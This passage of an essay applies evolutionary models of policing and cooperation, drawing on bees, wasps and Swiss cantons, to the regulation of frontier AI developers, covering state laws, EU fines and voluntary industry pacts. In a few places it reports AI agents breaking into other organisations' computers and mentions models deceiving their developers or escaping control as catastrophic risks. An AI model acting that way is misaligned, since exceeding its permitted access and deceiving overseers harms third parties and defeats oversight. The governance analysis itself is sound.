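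This result conflicts with the Michod and Roze model, in which a lower mutation rate helps the group. It suggests that a transition can begin without suppressing cheats. But the lines without cheats are the better comparison for AI governance, because their mats did better without becoming a new kind of organism, and AI governance needs only stability. The researchers also enforced the rule, so the bacteria did not have to.

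### Whether fitness can decouple

Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpreted the first row of the table as fitness decoupling, because the groups' success had risen while their cells' success had fallen. Three of the four researchers and two new colleagues later rejected that interpretation in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022). They point out that the experiment measured the success of groups over a whole life cycle but counted cells partway through it. The success of groups and the success of their cells cannot diverge when both are measured over the same events. For example, if mats contain a million cells on average and the number of mats doubles, the number of cells in mats doubles too. They prove this for any population in which the mix of group sizes becomes stable.

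In their analysis, a cell's fitness can mean three things: its growth inside one group, its growth if it could not form groups, or its growth counting every birth and death, including those of whole groups. Only the third has to equal the group's fitness. The second corresponds to counterfactual fitness, which they consider useful for detecting tradeoffs but not a cause of the transition. In clusters of yeast, for example, long cells pack together better than round ones, but round cells do better alone. Selection in clusters would favour long cells even if they also did better alone.

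A different proposed sign of a transition is that the group escapes a tradeoff that constrained its members. Some cyanobacteria both photosynthesise and take nitrogen from the air, but the oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen. Certain single-celled species therefore photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen at night. *Anabaena*, which grows in chains, does both at once by leaving nitrogen capture to specialised cells. Two of the evolved *Pseudomonas* lines may also have escaped a tradeoff, since their mats persisted better without containing fewer cells.

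Michod's reply addresses an earlier paper by Andrew Black, Bourrat and Rainey, which called fitness decoupling and "fitness transfer" metaphors. He concedes that "transfer" may wrongly suggest that a fixed quantity of fitness passes from cells to groups. He keeps "decoupling" for the difference between a group's fitness and what its cells could achieve alone. The proof does not refute decoupling in this sense, because it concerns the actual fitness of cells in groups. The difference measures how much the members depend on the group, but does not explain why they came to depend on it.

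### From firms to AI developers

The Price equation does not require genes, so it can also describe organisations. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts it to firms that contain both people and AI agents. Performance here is the quality of a person's or AI agent's work, and fitness is their success in gaining influence or resources. A person gains fitness through promotion or a larger budget, and an AI agent through wider use or more computing power.

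One term of Harré's equation measures whether better-performing teams grow. Two more measure whether better-performing people and AI systems gain influence within their teams. The last two measure whether successful people work with better AI systems and whether widely used AI systems work with better-performing people. These last two terms can be negative, for instance if a firm gives its best AI tools to its weakest staff. Harré gives no estimates from real firms and lists measuring the last two terms as an open problem. The firm also defines what counts as performance, and its definition need not include safety.

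Harré also gives an example of a conflict mediator, a penalty that grows with each offence. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting saves a player one year in jail whatever the other does. If the penalty starts at 0.4 years and rises by 0.4 years with each offence, a player still gains by defecting the first two times. An escalating penalty may work for minor breaches, but an AI developer whose first serious breach could be catastrophic would have to face the full penalty from the start.

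To apply these models to the AI industry, an analyst would treat the companies as the members. Some of the quantities are much easier to measure than others:

| Quantity in the models | Possible measure for developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A member's fitness | Growth in revenue, users or computing power | Many causes besides safety choices |
| Cooperation | Time and money spent on testing, results of outside audits | Companies supply much of the data |
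| Mutation rate | How often companies weaken safety commitments | Some changes are improvements |
| Heritability | Whether safeguards carry over to the next model | New models may need new safeguards |
| The group's fitness | Accidents and losses to the public | The worst accidents may never have happened before |

With these data, an analyst could check whether careful developers grow more slowly than careless ones, which would suggest that the market rewards carelessness. But there are only a few frontier developers, and one hit product could reverse the result. Comparing whole groups is harder still, because few separately governed AI industries exist. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes a related problem with human societies, which do not clearly reproduce as units. Dinah Davison and Michod respond by assigning fitness to sets of cultural traditions instead of social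 groups. An analyst of AI could likewise track which safety practices spread from company to company, without defining the fitness of an industry.

### What a developer would lose by leaving

Counterfactual fitness is easier to apply because it concerns one developer at a time. Suppose a developer in a governed group makes a profit of $100 million a year after spending $15 million on the safety work the group requires. If the group were a voluntary industry body and the developer could leave without losing customers, it would make $115 million outside. If leaving also cost it a market worth $40 million in profit, it would make only $75 million and would do better to stay. If it lost its supply of advanced chips as well, its profit might fall to almost nothing, much as a liver cell would have no fitness outside the body.

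A developer can move abroad and still be subject to the rules it tried to leave. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer would have to give up European customers to escape it. Real departures can give a rough idea of how much a developer loses by leaving. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. It returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check, which suggests that it preferred making these changes to losing the Italian market.

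A cell depends on its body because it has lost abilities that its ancestors had. A developer that left a governed group would keep its staff, models and methods, so it would depend on the group only if the group controlled markets, chips or other things it needed. Another government could weaken that control by offering the same things on easier terms.

A developer that would lose too much by leaving may still cheat, just as most cancer cells would die outside the body but outgrow their neighbours inside it. That loss would deter it from escaping the rules, but the rules must also make cutting corners unprofitable.

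## Policing: why self-interested members suppress one another

A rule makes cheating unprofitable only if someone enforces it, and the enforcer usually bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. In biology, policing is action that members or a specialised body take, at some sacrifice to themselves, that reduces what others gain by competing inside the group. *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (Frank, 2003) traces the idea back to Adam Smith, who argued that people with enough common interest in their group would combine against members who harmed it. But each of them would do even better by leaving that work to the others.

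In a short 1995 paper, *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, the biologist Steven Frank had shown how policing could evolve anyway. He explained the result more fully a year later.

### Competition without policing

The model starts with a group whose members compete for something they share, such as pasture. Each member has a level of competitiveness, *z*, and the group's average is *z̄*. A member's fitness is

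*w* = (*z* / *z̄*) × (1 − *z̄*)

The first factor is the member's share of the resources relative to the average share. The second is the group output that remains after the damage from competition. A herder who grazes twice as many animals as the average gets twice the average share, but heavier grazing leaves less grass for everyone.

Suppose all members have the same competitiveness, *z*, and one of them becomes slightly more competitive. By the definition of relatedness (*r*), the group's average competitiveness then rises by *r* times as much. For each unit of extra competitiveness, the member's share grows by a proportion (1 − *r*)/*z*, and the group's output shrinks by a proportion *r*/(1 − *z*). Competing harder stops increasing the member's fitness when these proportions are equal, which happens at *z* = 1 − *r*, where fitness is *r*. Clones (*r* = 1) would therefore not compete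 at all, while members with an *r* of 0.05 would destroy 95% of their group's potential output.

Even unrelated members have an *r* above zero in this model. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, stresses that this is because each member belongs to the group it affects. In a group of five unrelated members, each accounts for a fifth of the group average, so *r* is 1/5. Their competitiveness settles at 0.8 and their fitness at 0.2.

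### When policing spreads

Frank then gives each member a second trait, *a*, the effort it puts into policing. The group's average effort is *ā*, and *c* is the cost of policing to the member that does it:

*w* = [*ā* − *ca* + (1 − *ā*) *z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*) *z̄*]

Here, policing divides a fraction *ā* of the resources equally among members, however competitive they are, and only the competition it fails to restrain reduces the group's output.

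Imagine a member that starts to police a little in a group where nobody else does. The effort costs it a proportion *ca* of its fitness. The group's average policing rises by *ra*, which saves *ra*(1 − *r*) of output. Since output was only *r* to begin with, this is a proportional gain of *a*(1 − *r*). Policing therefore spreads if 1 − *r* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if

*r* < 1 − *c*

Low relatedness favours policing because unrestrained members do so much damage that even a small improvement is worth the effort. Closely related members already restrain themselves, so they gain less from the same effort.

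A group of five unrelated members with a policing cost of 0.1 easily meets the condition. The table shows each member's fitness if some members police fully and competitiveness stays at 0.8.

| Members that police | Fitness of each one that does | Fitness of each one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.612 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.90 | – |

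In every mixed group, members that do not police do better than those that do, yet each non-policing member would raise its own fitness by starting to police. The first to police raises its fitness from 0.20 to 0.324, although its four neighbours gain even more, and the last raises its fitness from 0.84 to 0.90. Members that care only about their own success can therefore go from no policing to full policing one at a time.

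Getting started is easier than finishing, however. Once everyone polices fully, a member that eases off saves some of the cost and exposes the group to a little competition. Full policing holds only if that competition would do enough damage, which requires

*z* > *c* / [*r*(1 − *c*)]

For full policing to last in the group of five, competitiveness must exceed 0.56 if policing costs 0.1, so the 0.8 in the table is enough. If policing costs 0.2, competitiveness must exceed 1.25. But a competitiveness of 1 already destroys everything in an unpoliced group, and if 1 is the maximum, full policing fails. At that level, a member that halved its policing while the other four policed fully would raise its fitness from 0.80 to 0.81.

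That ceiling also limits group size. At most eight unrelated members can sustain full policing if it costs 0.1, and at most three if it costs 0.2. Five could sustain it at any cost below about 0.17.

### Supporting the rules while straining against them

Frank sets no upper limit on competitiveness. As policing increases, each member gains by competing harder, because policing blocks most of the damage to the group and the member still wins a larger share of whatever remains in dispute. In the fully policed group of five, competitiveness rises from 0.8 to about 4.4 if policing costs 0.1, and to 5 if it costs 0.2. Both levels are high enough to sustain full policing. Without an upper limit, full policing persists whenever policing can spread.

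As a result, members give up something to make the division of resources fair, but they also put more effort than before into getting around it. Neither behaviour undermines the other as long as policing is complete. A member benefits when its neighbours cannot compete, and it also benefits from competing wherever it still can. A company could likewise lobby sincerely for a safety law that binds its whole industry and then look for loopholes in it.

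Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until it reaches the surface. In the group of five, with competitiveness at 4.4, a drop in policing from 100% to 90% would destroy 44% of the group's output. A drop to 77% would destroy all of it, leaving members worse off than if they had never had policing.

This danger depends on competitiveness having no fitness penalty. When Frank added a penalty, members competed less, and groups often settled at intermediate levels of both competitiveness and policing. When policing was high, competitiveness tended to fall, because competing lowered members' fitness and gained them little. Whether a policed group becomes less competitive or is only held in check therefore depends partly on how much fitness members lose by trying to evade policing.

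### Objections to the model

Frank's condition makes policing look easy to evolve among unrelated members, partly because he assumes that policing uses up a fraction of the group's output, which is a tiny amount when competition has ruined the group. In a group of 200 unrelated members, fitness without policing is 0.005, and policing at a *c* of 0.1 takes only a tenth of that, or 0.0005.

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, removed this assumption and found that selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. A small change to Frank's formula illustrates why. If policing lowered a member's fitness by a fixed 0.1 however little the group produced, it would spread only when *r*(1 − *r*) was greater than 0.1, or *r* was between about 0.11 and 0.89. Close relatives would have little competition to suppress, and members of a large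 group of strangers would lose more by policing than they gained. Policing would spread in a group of five strangers but not in a group of nine.

Frank also assumes that policing restores everything that selfishness would have destroyed, which often overstates its benefit. A worker bee uses food and time to lay an egg, and the colony does not recover all of that when another worker eats the egg. When El Mouden and colleagues allowed for such losses, full policing never evolved. They also found that policing was less likely in large groups and where relatives competed with one another, and that it was easier for a population to keep than to acquire.

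A different objection is that the outcome Frank predicted would evolve extremely slowly. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, gave Frank's two traits explicit genes and followed them through families of full and half siblings. They found the same long-run outcome, but the number of generations needed to approach it was on the order of one over the square of the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of one in 100,000, that is about ten billion generations. It takes this long because mutations in the two traits must occur in the right order. For example, a gene for strong policing may disappear if it arises before members are competitive enough to make it worthwhile.

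Populations can settle into stable mixtures of police and "civilians", who benefit from policing without contributing to it. An industry body that relies on volunteers could easily end up with a similar mixture.

Brandvain and Wade also show that kinship can favour policing, contrary to a common reading of Frank that treats the two as alternatives. At a given level of competition, selection among families favoured policing about twice as strongly in full siblings as in half siblings, because a policing member's relatives tend to share both its genes and the benefits of policing. Low relatedness favours policing only indirectly, by making members more competitive.

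In all these models, policing improves the group at once. Punishment often pays off only later, if at all. In his 2003 review, Frank modelled a group whose cooperative members can expel selfish ones after a first period and then enjoy a better group in a second. Expulsion spreads if

*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*) / (1 − *d*)

where *c* is the cost of expelling others, *d* is the fitness a member gives up by cooperating, and *K* is the importance of the second period relative to the first. For five unrelated members that give up 0.4 by cooperating, *c* must be below 0.33 if the two periods matter equally. If the second matters only a tenth as much, *c* must be below 0.03. Members with little stake in the group's future will therefore expel cheaters only if doing so costs them almost nothing.

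### Honeybees

The best-known police in nature are honeybee workers. They cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to the males in its colony depends on how many mates the queen has had:

| Male | Queen mated once | Queen mated with ten males |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own son | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another worker's son | 0.375 on average | 0.15 on average |
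| The queen's son | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A worker is always most closely related to its own sons, so it gains by laying eggs. If the queen has had more than two mates, a worker also gains by replacing other workers' sons with the queen's. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) predicted that workers would destroy one another's eggs.

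*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) reports the results of a test in which workers in 20 colonies were given male eggs laid by workers and by queens. After 24 hours, only 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. Workers may have removed some of the missing queen-laid eggs by mistake, and others may have been lost because of handling.

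Honey bee workers still lay eggs despite policing. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used inherited variants of an enzyme to identify eggs that could not be the queen's. Of 413 male eggs collected within two hours of laying, eight had certainly come from workers, compared with four of 1,549 collected after up to 16 hours. When Visscher put 92 worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies, half were gone in about 27 minutes. Correcting for eggs that workers had already removed, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%. However, only about 0.1% of adult males are workers' sons.

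Honeybee policing looks much like Frank's double standard, since workers as a class both lay and destroy eggs, although very few individuals lay. But the reason for policing differs from the one in his 1995 model. Frank points out that relatedness can favour policing that only transfers reproduction from workers to the queen, without making the colony more productive.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, contrast the relatedness explanation with one based on efficiency, in which workers police because egg-laying by workers harms the colony. A synopsis of their study, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), reports that efficiency matters and that relatedness is not the whole explanation. Efficiency would account for policing in species whose queens mate only once, where relatedness alone predicts that workers will tolerate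 one another's sons.

Some egg-eating may not be policing. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* hardly ever lay eggs while their queen is fertile, yet they eat worker-laid eggs. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that they may destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar. According to *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), the precise conditions under which policing evolves are still unclear.

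### Comparing bees and wasps

If policing makes egg-laying pointless, fewer workers should lay where policing is more effective. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in honeybees and nine species of wasp, all with a single queen per colony. They measured effectiveness by how much worse worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones, and dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the range:

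| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Egg-laying workers, queen present | Egg-laying workers, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, the correlation between effective policing and worker egg-laying was −0.94, and it remained strong after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Workers also laid more eggs where they were more closely related, the reverse of what voluntary restraint would produce. In colonies that had lost their queen, where workers do not police, workers laid fewer eggs where they were more closely related (a correlation of −0.79). These results agree with Frank's model, in which kinship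 produces some restraint by itself but policing can produce much more.

Ten species are a small sample, and a correlation cannot prove that policing caused the restraint. Losing a queen also changes more than policing, because it leaves the workers as the only source of new eggs. Still, the honeybee figures are hard to explain by kinship. Honeybee workers are the least related in the sample and lay the least when the queen is present, but they lay the most when she is gone.

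Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, had predicted this effect. Policing can suppress selfish acts directly and also remove the incentive to attempt them. In insects, the second effect evolves over many generations, because workers that waste effort on doomed eggs pass on fewer genes, whereas a company can work out in advance that cheating would not benefit it.

### Swiss cantons

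Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, applied the same theory to the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces under one federal criminal code. He measured policing by police spending per resident and cheating by recorded crimes per resident. He replaced relatedness with an index of similarity, which was higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller share of foreigners. At the extremes, Geneva spent about 794 francs per resident on police and recorded 141 crimes per 1,000 residents, while Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton, spent 242 and recorded 27.

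The theory predicts that similar people commit fewer crimes, that they need less policing, and that more policing reduces crime. The 2009 data supported the first two predictions. Greater similarity correlated with less crime (−0.81, after controlling for police spending) and with lower police spending (−0.54). But cantons that spent more on police had more crime (+0.70). Kümmerli attributes this to cantons hiring police in response to crime, so he compared changes between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that increased spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 residents, and in the six that reduced it, crime rose by 1.8.

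Kümmerli overstates this result by calling it full support for the theory. The change over time involves only 22 cantons and two years, and the difference between the groups was significant only in a one-tailed test. The similarity index is also a weak stand-in for relatedness. Cantons with large populations and many foreigners tend to contain cities, which attract commuters, nightlife and theft for reasons unrelated to how alike their residents are. Kümmerli warns against inferring causes from the correlations and proposes laboratory experiments that vary similarity directly.

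The economic studies he cites are better evidence on whether policing works. Some used changes in police numbers that crime had not caused, such as extra deployments after a terrorist attack, and generally found that more police meant less crime. The studies do not show that citizens would police one another unprompted, as members do in Frank's model. Swiss law requires taxpayers to fund the police, so they mostly cannot leave the cost to others, but this arrangement needs a state that can collect taxes.

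### What effective policing requires

Police must recognise cheating in time to stop it and without much effort. Honeybee workers can tell most worker-laid eggs from the queen's, usually within hours and probably by smell. They cannot tell the larvae apart, so a worker-laid egg that hatches is safe. In rare colonies, some workers lay eggs that smell like the queen's and escape destruction. Similar mimicry can defeat any inspection that relies on a recognisable sign, including a safety test that an AI developer can prepare for. Police that destroy everything suspicious will also destroy some of what they are meant to protect.

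Enforcement must also require little effort or risk from whoever carries it out. A worker bee that eats a rival's egg risks little and gains food. Where policing is more demanding, members of a large group may do too little of it, since El Mouden and colleagues found that policing is less likely to evolve in large groups. Groups can avoid this by supporting a specialised enforcer with compulsory contributions, or by leaving the work to stronger members, who can do it more easily. Both solutions raise the question of who restrains the enforcer.

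Finally, the sanction must leave the cheater with nothing to gain. Eating a worker's egg removes her benefit from laying it but adds no penalty. That is enough in honeybees, where fewer than one worker-laid egg in 100 survives, so even a slight disadvantage to laying outweighs the expected benefit. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, by contrast, worker-laid eggs survive 59% as often as the queen's, and about a third of the workers have active ovaries.

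Penalties have to be larger when detection is less reliable. Suppose a firm gains $30 million by cheating and inspectors catch one case in three. If they only confiscate the profit, the firm still keeps $20 million on average. To make cheating lose money on average, they would have to take more than $90 million each time they caught the firm, and that threat works only if the firm has that much to lose.

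## Regulators and industry bodies as police of AI developers

By late 2026, three US states and the European Union had passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the developers had made several voluntary arrangements. A public regulator is a specialised enforcer, while an industry body relies on its members to police one another. Like honeybee workers, both have to notice cheating in time, have the resources to act on it, and make sure the cheater gains nothing.

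### Four laws

California acted first with a law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

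New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to evaluate large developers and publish annual reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

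The EU's AI Act sets more of the duties itself. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. (The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but that delay does not cover these duties.)

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
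| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Emergency office reviews reports, attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Independent auditor, attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

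### Whether regulators would notice

California law mostly requires a developer to keep promises that it wrote itself. Suppose one company promises in its framework to have an outside test for weapons-related abilities before every release, while a rival promises only to consider such tests. If both skip the test, only the first has broken its framework. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. But a large developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so rivals, journalists and legislators can at least see when it weakens a promise.

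Serious incidents can also escape the reporting rules. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The other reportable events are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported. Such break-ins have already happened outside laboratory exercises. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, whereas honeybee workers act before harm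 occurs by removing eggs before they hatch.

Employees are better placed than a state office to see trouble early. California protects staff responsible for assessing critical risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This part of the law most resembles policing in a hive, where the police live among those they watch. It costs the state little, but employees who report still risk their careers, because in a small industry a future employer may remember who complained.

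The Illinois audit is the only state measure under which an outsider regularly checks developers' compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, report every departure from the law and recommend improvements. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. But the audit concerns compliance with the law, so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. Because audits are annual, a developer could also release a model and replace it between two of them.

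### Who pays for enforcement

Taxpayers fund public enforcement, so it does not depend on volunteers. Illinois can also charge large developers fees to cover the agency's costs, so no developer can benefit from supervision of its rivals while refusing to pay for it.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations of SB 53 or SB 315, so enforcement depends on that office's willingness to bring cases. A lawsuit against a frontier developer would require staff who understand both the technology and the company's internal records. If the attorney general gives priority to other cases, customers and rivals cannot sue instead.

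### Fines measured in minutes

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $95,000 a minute. It would take in enough to pay California's maximum fine for one violation in ten and a half minutes:

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three states, first violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes |
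| RAISE Act as first passed, first violation | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| RAISE Act as first passed, later violations | $30 million | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

New York's legislators cut the RAISE Act's fines to a tenth of the original amounts before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. California's legislators also lowered the maximum fine in their law from $10 million during drafting.

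However, deterrence depends on what a company gains by cheating, and revenue is only a rough guide to that gain. If skipping a safety test would bring in $30 million of profit, a $1 million fine would not deter the company even if punishment were certain. The EU's maximum of $1.5 billion would deter it as long as regulators punished more than one breach in 50. For a smaller developer with $1 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is only $30 million, so skipping the test for the same profit would be worthwhile unless punishment was certain. Fines based on turnover are least effective at deterring a small company that stands to gain a lot from cheating, which may be the kind of company most tempted to cheat.

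Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU's privacy law, a record at the time. The fine was about 1% of Meta's revenue, and the law allowed 4%. A 1% fine would cost the $50 billion company $500 million, so breaking the rules for the $30 million prize would still lose money on average if regulators punished more than 6% of breaches.

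The AI Office has a stronger sanction than a fine, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. A company could then lose the European customers it was competing for, as well as some money. SB 53 does not give California this power.

The three state laws are more useful for detecting cheating than for punishing it. A defender could reasonably answer that legislators meant them mainly to expose information. The California legislature declared that it wanted more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Published frameworks and incident reports might lead customers to leave a careless company, or help injured people sue it. A violation could also bring several fines rather than one. Even so, the deterrent has to come mostly from outside the statutes.

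### Companies' promises to police themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund safety research and develop common practices, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Sharing this information helps members notice dangers, and each can benefit from a warning without giving up much. But the Forum does not inspect or fine its members, so it lacks most of what biologists mean by policing.

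Leading developers also have their own safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they will apply as models grow more capable. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause is understandable, since the company would otherwise be an altruist among cheaters, but it means that one developer's carelessness could weaken another's safeguards. SB 53 has since made such frameworks legally binding in California, although the companies still write them.

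In July 2023, seven companies agreed to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included internal and external security tests before release. Nine more companies joined later. Researchers then scored how well all 16 had kept their commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

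The six highest scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. This could mean that the Forum improves its members, or only that more careful companies joined. The scores also measure disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero. For a police force, such secrecy is almost as bad as misconduct, because nobody outside can tell a secretive but careful company from a careless one.

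### The White House Accord

The newest voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps as internal controls, an external auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Some companies were already taking some of these steps.

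According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the one-page accord, was its main drafter and circulated the draft, though he was one of the people it would restrain. It had no penalties or timetable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

Under the timetable announced on 3 December, the signatories agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to the White House (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised to publish a plan for technical controls by then and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in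 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

In Frank's model of policing, members restrain one another, but each signatory of the Accord mostly watches itself. Google has no right to inspect Meta, and Meta would face no agreed penalty if its auditor found a problem. The auditors could still improve detection, especially if they published their findings, but the effect would depend largely on how executives responded to warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report from the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, and that some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

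Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It may gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely advertised its compliance might be deceiving its customers. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* explains that the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against unsupported claims about AI without a special AI law. Such enforcement would punish a company that lied about an audit without requiring any company to have one.

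### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries show how much difference inspection and sanctions make. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. INPO inspects every plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It gives each plant a grade, which the heads of the other operators learn at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade hurts a manager's reputation and costs the company money.

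Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, it took both bodies to force change. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the owners had seen that the government would close a plant.

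Even together, INPO and the Commission missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical manufacturers' association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. During the programme's first decade, the association neither required independent checks nor expelled companies for breaking the codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 and found no sign that members cut pollution faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that plants in the programme released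 about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it.

Yet the same two economists found that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by more than half. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mainly harms its neighbours. Members could gain from following the accident codes even if nobody checked, so shared advice was enough. Following the pollution codes meant spending money for other people's benefit, so members needed an enforcer to make them comply.

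The same division probably applies to AI. Developers have good reason to adopt one another's methods for preventing model theft or stopping an agent from deleting a customer's files. They have less reason to delay a profitable model because of a small chance of disaster for everyone. For that kind of restraint, the current Accord looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. It has external auditors, which Responsible Care at first lacked, but they aren't backed by peer inspections, an insurer or a regulator.

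A body like INPO would be harder for AI developers to set up than it was for nuclear operators, because AI developers compete with one another and worry about revealing secrets and breaking antitrust law. In the 1980s most US electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an operator could reveal a weakness to another without losing customers. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended an INPO-like body for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies, unlike electricity companies, compete with one another and would have the same two worries.

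### When restraint looks like a cartel

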